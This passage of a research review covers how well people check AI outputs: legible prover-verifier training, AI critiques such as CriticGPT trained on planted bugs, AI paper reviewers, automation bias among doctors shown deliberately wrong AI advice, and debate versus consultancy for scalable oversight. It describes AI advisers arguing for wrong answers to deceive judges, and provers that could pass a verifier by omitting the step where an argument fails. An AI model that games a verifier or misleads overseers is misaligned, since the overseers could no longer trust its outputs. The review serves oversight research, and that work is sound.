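Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, planted errors in solutions to school maths problems and had 125 students check the solutions with no time limit. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly. Those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram judged 85.6% correctly and were slightly faster, though chance could explain the difference in speed. Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, and there were too few correct solutions to learn much about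 false alarms. Students also found the wrong step 85.2% of the time with the diagram and 66.1% with plain text, which is better evidence that the diagram helped.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants and found that plain text did best.

| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms | Participants who preferred it |
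|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, and about half of those solutions were sound, so the gap in false alarms comes from roughly three judgements per format. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is harder to attribute to chance. Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning looked on the screen, whereas Lim and colleagues had a model write a new solution for each format. This difference may explain why the two studies disagree about structure. In Lim's study, participants' preferences poorly predicted how well they checked solutions.

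A clearer layout can also make people less careful. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to judge a model's answer to a maths or reading question. Some saw coloured highlights linking facts in the question to the places where the answer used them.

| | Plain text | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 72.2% | 54.8% |

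The HoT researchers point out that models are usually right, so highlighting would still raise people's overall accuracy on ordinary work. If 10% of answers were wrong, for example, people would judge 81.5% of them correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. But 5.6% of the answers they accepted with highlights would be wrong, compared with 3.8% for plain text. Tidy solutions might reassure readers in the same way, so it would help to have separate figures for right and wrong solutions from Kirchner's test.

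### Work without an answer key

Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key to label solutions for the verifier and to decide when to reward the prover. A legal argument or a business plan has no such key. Human ratings could replace it, but the verifier would then learn the raters' mistakes. The researchers hope that a model trained on many kinds of problems with known answers would also write clearly about other things, but they could not test this because they trained on only one set of maths problems.

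*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how people check reasoning about moral questions, where it is often unclear which answer is right. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI model's moral verdict with its reasoning. In most cases, the researchers had planted a flaw in the reasoning. People reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those missing an important step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the cases with sound reasoning. Confident wording lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39%, and people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report one.

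AI models given the same task also missed omissions most often. This shared weakness in one way supports using a model in place of a person, but it could also make training harmful. A prover could pass such a verifier's check by leaving out the step where its argument fails, and people would tend to miss the gap too. With maths problems, the answer key shows that the solution is wrong, so the verifier can learn from it in the next round. Without a key, the verifier might never learn to check for missing steps.

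## AI-written critiques given to human reviewers

Prover-verifier training changes a model's output to make it easier for people to check. A developer can instead leave the output unchanged and give the reviewer a *critique*, a written list of the output's problems. If an AI model writes the critique, the reviewer has help finding flaws but must decide which of the listed problems are real.

### Critiques of summaries

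In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to write critiques by imitating examples, then tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws in short summaries of a text. Some summaries, written by models or people, had natural flaws. Others had flaws that people had planted to mislead the reader. The critiques helped evaluators find flaws of both kinds that they would otherwise have missed. According to OpenAI's overview of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators found flaws "much more often" when shown critiques.

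Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. Their summaries were harder to criticise, but on most tasks they were still better than smaller models at criticising their own work. This matters because critiques would become less useful if models' mistakes became subtle faster than their critiques improved.

The measurements also suggested that even large models may be able to recognise flaws that their critiques leave out, in which case the critiques don't help reviewers find those flaws.

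### Bugs planted for CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to computer code, with a critic from the GPT-4 family called CriticGPT. They trained it mostly on planted bugs:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. If an AI critic finds the bug every time, the contractor is supposed to plant a harder one.
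4. The contractor rates several critiques of the altered code, including whether each one mentions the planted bug.
5. The researchers use the ratings to train a reward model and then the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

One of the paper's examples is a Python function that should create a list of *n* separate lists. The original code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, does this, but the contractor changed it to `[[]] * n`, which creates one inner list and refers to it *n* times, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. Both versions print the same result at first, so a reviewer who runs the function once will see nothing wrong.

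The planted bugs made the critiques easier to rate. Without a known bug to refer to, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They might prefer a critique for its style, or be unable to check an obscure claim in it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, although an AI model made that comparison.

To compare CriticGPT with people, the researchers asked contractors to review code containing bugs that someone else had planted. The contractors came from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs. The paper charts the human detection rate but doesn't give a number. Raters who did not know where each critique came from preferred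 CriticGPT's to a person's more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for naturally occurring ones.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' low detection rate, in order of importance:

- They made fewer comments when they worked without AI help.
- They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
- Some of the bugs were simply hard to spot.

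The first reason partly restates the result, since people who find fewer bugs have less to write about. But it may also mean that contractors stopped early, as some of the BMJ's referees may have done. Lack of time seems a less likely explanation, because the altered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens, and 50 minutes should have been enough to read one several times.

The contractors tried to keep only bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, which should have favoured human reviewers. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on thousands of bugs made in the same way, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because ordinary ChatGPT also did better than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models, but they consider these contractors representative of the experienced contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers.

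### Bugs caught and bugs invented

AI critics face the same trade-off between catches and false alarms as human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues found that models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

They controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. For each piece of code, the critic produces 28 candidate critiques, and a program selects the one with the highest value of

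score = *r* + λ*h*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of passages the critique highlights as problems, and λ is a number the researchers choose. Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and two highlights, and another has 1.4 and five highlights. If λ is 0, the program picks the shorter critique. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, so it picks the longer one. The longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

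Contractors working with CriticGPT balanced thoroughness against false alarms and trivial complaints better than the models could on their own. They started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. Their final critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those of people working alone. The critiques had fewer false alarms and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

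The contractors improved the critiques mostly by removing bad comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own, which explains why the teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), raters comparing critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs preferred those written by a person working with AI to those by an unaided person about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The paper also acknowledges that people sometimes made mistakes after reading about a problem the AI had invented. The experiment could not measure how often this would lead reviewers to reject good work, because all the code in the comparison had a known bug.

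### Answers already rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code, so they differed from the critic's training material. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

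The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general, so the two percentages do not show that critiques quadrupled detection. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, for example, 24% of those would be only 6% of the total. Reviewers may also have believed some false complaints, since these answers had no planted flaws to check against. The result does show that many top-rated answers had problems that a person would recognise once they were pointed out. It also suggests using critics to choose which answers deserve a second look.

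In another experiment, which used harder code, contractors did about as well without critiques as with them, with no significant difference. They saw two solutions to a programming problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage. To find problems that were hard for people to judge, they had the model attempt each problem many times, but gave the critic only one attempt per solution. They also used an early version of the critic, without the search procedure. Still, unlike the comparisons of written critiques, this experiment measured whether people reached the right verdict.

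### Developers who started from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested AI assistance on longer programs and found that it did not improve detection of planted flaws. The researchers recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. They planted 48 issues in 12 programs, which were 75 to 528 lines long and did simple jobs such as playing noughts and crosses or managing a to-do list. Most of the issues were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or a comment that didn't match what the code did, and the rest were functional bugs.

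The developers reviewed programs under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. They started with no existing review, with a review by ChatGPT (which then used GPT-4), or with a complete list of the planted issues. The researchers wrote this list themselves, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers it was generated automatically. The third condition imitated a future AI reviewer that finds every important problem.

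| | No review | AI review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported in total (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in the AI review. ChatGPT had found 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers added very few. If they had found half of the planted issues it missed, they would have reached about 71%, but that may be too much to expect because the remaining issues were probably harder than average.

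Developers given an AI review also searched less widely. They mostly commented on the parts of the code that the review flagged, while unaided developers commented on many different parts. The average final review in the AI-assisted group contained 11.8 issues, about 7.1 from ChatGPT and 4.7 from the developer. Unaided developers reported 7.7.

Most of the extra issues in the AI-assisted reviews were minor. Two outside developers rated the issues' severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. One severe bug that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

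The results show no drop in the severe issues developers found with an AI review, although the paper's conclusion could be read as reporting one. After adjusting for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience, Tufano and colleagues estimated that an AI review left the odds of finding a planted issue almost exactly unchanged. The study was small, though, and the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double. A reviewer who would otherwise find 50% of the issues could therefore find anywhere from 33% to 66% with an AI review.

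The AI review did not save time either, because developers had to read and check its comments. They took 14 minutes longer on average with it, although chance could explain the difference.

CriticGPT may have helped its users more than ChatGPT did because it was a better assistant. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did alone, so the contractors could improve their reviews by keeping its comments. ChatGPT found slightly fewer planted issues than unaided developers, so those who relied on it had little to gain. With the complete review, developers reported nearly all the planted issues. That review had no false complaints, so the experiment does not show how well people would have resisted wrong advice.

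Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI review only after they have finished their own. This should preserve the wider search and still let the AI review add anything they missed. Tufano and colleagues did not test this order, and it would not save any time.

### Experts and models on the same flawed answers

CriticGPT's contractors were experienced but did not always know the subject. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human specialists in several fields. It collected long answers to difficult questions, with experts' descriptions of the errors in them. Some errors were natural mistakes by AI models, and people or models planted the others. The table shows how often the best model and the human experts identified the specific error in a flawed answer or sentence.

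| Material | Best AI model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Answers about surgery | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Answers about Lojban, an invented language | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

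The medical and surgical answers came from different collections, so the clinicians' results do not show that three people do much better than one. Recchia and colleagues note, however, that several clinicians together might have beaten the single clinician's 34%. Another AI model judged whether each explanation described the same error as the expert's, which may have biased the results towards some writing styles.

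Both people and models did worst on arguments that gave a wrong reason for the right verdict. Checking the verdict doesn't help there, and the experts often disagreed about what the error was.

*FindTheFlaws* also includes graduate-level science and university mathematics problems, but it has no human baseline for them. The "expert baseline" it reports for these problems comes from an AI model that had seen the correct solution. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the AI column probably understates what current models can do.

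### AI reviewers of scientific papers

In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he ran in June 2026, caught 71. Two commercial services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, caught 57 and 30. Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper, compared with about 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

Together, the 11 systems in his main comparison caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. If the errors had been equally hard to catch and the systems had been independent, they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, so the benefit of pooling came from using different models.

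These detection rates depend heavily on which errors the experimenters choose. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models quickly found them, so he replaced them with harder ones. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models plant errors that each undermined a main claim of a machine-learning paper. They then discarded every error that the same model could find again. Only about 5% of GPT-5's errors passed this and other checks.

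The final collection had 713 altered papers. The best of five models, GPT-5, included the planted error among its first ten suggestions for 39% of the papers, and among its first three for 19%. Xi and colleagues selected the errors to be hard for AI models, so the 39% does not estimate how often a model would find an ordinary mistake.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms as well as detection. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and also ran 12 AI reviewers on unaltered copies. One reviewer was their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models, runs calculations and looks up cited papers. The table's false-alarm rate is the share of firm complaints about the unaltered copies that were clearly wrong.

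| | Astrophysics errors found | Astrophysics false alarms | Machine-learning errors found | Machine-learning false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 61% | 9% | 64% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 3% | 77% | 4% |

These false-alarm rates exclude complaints that were vague or whose truth was unclear. Mathematical complaints were much less reliable than the rest. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical complaints about the astrophysics papers and 67% of those about the machine-learning papers were false, so an editor would need a mathematician to check them.

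Instructions made a large difference to some AI reviewers, as they did to Braz and colleagues' human reviewers. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked only to write a referee report, and 61% when given detailed instructions on what to check. It had the same tools in both cases, but wrote programs to check the papers' numbers only when it had the instructions.

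None of these three benchmarks of AI paper reviewers includes human reviewers. The best systems in Litvak's and Zubeldia's tests caught a much larger share of errors than the medical journals' referees, but those referees read different papers with different errors, and had to judge each paper as a whole. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to give the same altered papers to people, AI systems and people with AI help. AI models did most of the scoring. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check the detection results for only one paper, and Litvak checked only some of the results by hand.

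### Scientists' ratings of human and AI reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, included human reviewers but planted no errors. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

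| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards significantly more often than the best human reviewer's did. The other two models were not clearly better or worse than the best human reviewer.

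Reviewers who make only a few strong points do better on the percentages. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, whereas human reviews averaged about nine. The scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms from the best human reviewers and 259 from GPT-5.2, so an author would have received about twice as many fully useful criticisms from the best human reviewer. The researchers also told the AI systems, but not the human reviewers, to support each criticism with quotations.

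Without planted errors, the ratings cannot provide a detection rate, but they show how much reviewers overlap. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points a human reviewer had made, while another human raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and most of those were correct.

When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from two AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, against 3% for two human reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI agents that do research, cites a similar result for AI judges. A panel of nine made the same errors so often that it was worth about two independent votes. A journal that replaced one of its three human reviewers with an AI system would lose little variety, but if it replaced all three, authors would receive fewer than half of the criticisms that the human reviewers would have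 made.

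## Doctors given deliberately wrong AI advice

Developers who started from an AI review kept nearly nine in ten of its comments, which helps only when the comments are right. Medical researchers have studied how doctors respond to wrong AI advice by planting errors in it. A doctor sees an X-ray or reads about a patient, along with a diagnosis attributed to an AI system, and the researchers know which diagnoses are false.

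These experiments test for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. It can lead people to act on a machine's false alarm or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

### Mammograms with false ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system but was in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

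| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged over 15 years' experience, were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the ratings wrong. Dratsch said it was surprising that the suggestions swayed even them, in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

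Even if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the other 28, difficulty probably wouldn't explain most of the gap, because the mistakes leaned towards the suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists' ratings shifted towards it about three times as much as those of very experienced radiologists (4.0 against 1.2 on the researchers' measure of bias).

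### Doctors trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and ordinary medical resources. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

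Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

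These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been larger.

Wrong AI advice still misled doctors who had completed 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course.

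### Separating bias from difficulty

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI system may have found the case hard rather than followed the AI's advice. To tell which, researchers need to compare how doctors judge the same cases with right advice, wrong advice and no advice.

Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of a set of cases correctly on their own, 85% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 25 points, of which 15 are the benefit of right advice and only 10 are the harm of wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues gave both groups the same cases, which controls for difficulty, but they had no group without advice. Their 14-point gap therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice. Dratsch and colleagues also compared right suggestions with wrong ones.

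*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge the same 60 cases twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers didn't plant the AI's errors, but they deliberately chose many cases in which it had failed. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

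The AI had also marked 14 healthy cases as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI and 21% without it, although automation bias should have led them to recall more of these women for tests. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI gave the marked areas of a normal mammogram scores of only 10 and 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. Or readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, with the AI, in which case part of the drop in cancers found would reflect that reluctance and not trust in the AI. Everyone read without the AI first, so the order of the rounds may have mattered too.

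A Spanish trial shows how much of what looks like automation bias can be ordinary error. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, most of whom were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw the suggestions in only about half of them, chosen at random.

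When the assistant was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it in 57% of consultations where they could see its suggestion (29 of 51) and 40% where they could not (19 of 47). Without the consultations where the suggestion was hidden, all of the 57% would have looked like over-reliance. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval of about −3 to 37, so chance could explain it. A doctor who pursued the wrong idea may also have led the assistant to the same wrong diagnosis, because its input was limited to what the doctor chose to ask.

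A poor answer key can also exaggerate over-reliance, by counting some correct agreement with the AI as error. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people appeared to follow wrong AI advice in 15.6% of their judgements of 50 images. The figure fell to 11.4% after the researchers removed 23 ambiguous images, and to 7.8% when they also replaced the original labels with an independent standard set by radiologists.

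### How much experience helps

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* supports Dratsch's finding that experience reduces the harm. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when reading alone, but 23% with the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones.

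That last result is the best evidence that experience can remove the effect, but it is based on just 30 readings. Taib's experienced readers were much worse at finding the cancers that their AI missed. Experts may find it easier to dismiss a false mark, which shows them where to look, than to keep searching an image the AI left unmarked.

Doctors may also follow wrong advice when they think it comes from a human, so replacing an AI adviser with a human one would not necessarily solve the problem. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors accurate or inaccurate advice about chest X-rays and told them it came from either an AI system or a human radiologist. According to the summary of the study in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), doctors at every level of expertise were susceptible to wrong advice.

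### Explanations and citations

If doctors could see why an AI system recommends a diagnosis, they might notice when the reasoning is bad. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, more than twice as many doctors as in Qazi's trial. Each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The researchers left the model's own mistakes in the advice.

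| Advice | Cases where AI's first choice was wrong | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 of 20 | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 7 of 20 | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify the model's errors. It helped with this much more than the ranked list did, but no more than the short answer, a diagnosis with little explanation. Radiologists shown the reasoning were still more accurate than those given the short answer, at least partly because the model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step and radiologists followed more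 of its right answers. An earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), which *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes, also found that standard explanations did not prevent the harm from biased AI predictions.

Citations may make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

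In 48 decisions, the doctor had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Doctors who thought at least one passage supported the AI's answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases. Those who saw no support abandoned theirs in 2 of 25. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive, so the citations may not have caused the change of mind. Doctors who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read its citations more generously.

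### Deciding before seeing the advice

The usual proposal is that doctors reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two review protocols with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it. The table gives their accuracy on the findings where the answer key was most reliable.

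| | AI shown from the start | Radiologist decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding first did not increase the average time per image, which was about 190 seconds in both groups. However, times varied so much between people that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Deciding first protected radiologists only slightly from the AI's errors. Those who did so were less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and they changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where it disagreed with them. In the table, deciding first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong about 6% of all findings. There were so few participants,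 however, that chance could account for differences of this size. Radiologists who saw the AI's conclusions from the start were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, which could catch further errors in practice.

Chanda's doctors also decided first, but they often changed their minds. They adopted the AI's answer in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, but they also gave up 35% of their right answers when it was wrong. Fogliato's radiologists may have changed their minds so rarely because they saw only a verdict and a confidence score for each finding, whereas Chanda's doctors had to study the AI's evidence before giving a final answer. A first answer therefore records what a doctor thought before the advice arrived, but it does not guarantee that the doctor will stand by it.

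Dratsch has suggested other safeguards that his experiment did not test, including showing doctors the system's confidence level and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

### From the experiment to the clinic

Most of these experiments used an unrealistically high share of wrong advice: 30% in the main part of Dratsch's test, 50% for Qazi's treatment group and 47% in Taib's selection of cases. Chanda's system was more typical of a useful tool. It was wrong on about one in seven of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample.

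Planting wrong suggestions at a high rate exaggerates the total harm. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right about 62% of the time over the 40 mammograms. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 77% of the time. But doctors might miss a larger share of the wrong suggestions when a system is seldom wrong, just as baggage screeners miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare.

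Doctors may take more care with real patients than with test cases, and they can examine the patient again or ask a colleague. But they are also busier during normal work, and the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed more cancers then than in a test session.

Evidence from real care is mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This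 suggests that the doctors who received the assessment were not copying it, but the trial had no planted errors, so it does not show how many wrong assessments they would have caught.

Planting dangerous advice in the care of real patients would be unethical. A hospital could instead ask doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, as Chanda's doctors did, and compare both with the diagnosis that later tests confirm. With enough patients, the records would show how often doctors abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong one when the AI makes errors at its actual rate.

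## Lay judges checking AI answers with arguments, debate and search

Many people who check AI answers know too little about the subject to compare the answers with their own knowledge, as a doctor can with medical advice. AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising systems that know more, or can do more, than the people checking them. To study it, researchers have asked people to judge answers about a story they have not read, or a language they do not speak, with help from the AI itself.

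### One adviser or two

In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question the adviser before deciding. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's claims. Supporters of debate hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell convincingly, so that the adviser with the right answer usually wins.

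Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested both methods with 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced debaters. Each question was about a science fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and had one right and one wrong answer. Only the advisers could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round.

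Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of the consultant, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. The comparison was imperfect because the researchers added consultancy months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time.

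When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right in 87% of consultancies when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the AI advisers more convincing by using a newer version of GPT-4 and having an AI model choose the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Their 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no adviser. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised the judges' accuracy, while more persuasive consultants lowered it.

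*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate also beat consultancy on disputed factual claims, where judges may already have opinions. Its human judges reached 70.1% with debate.

All these advantages may depend on evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, the debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

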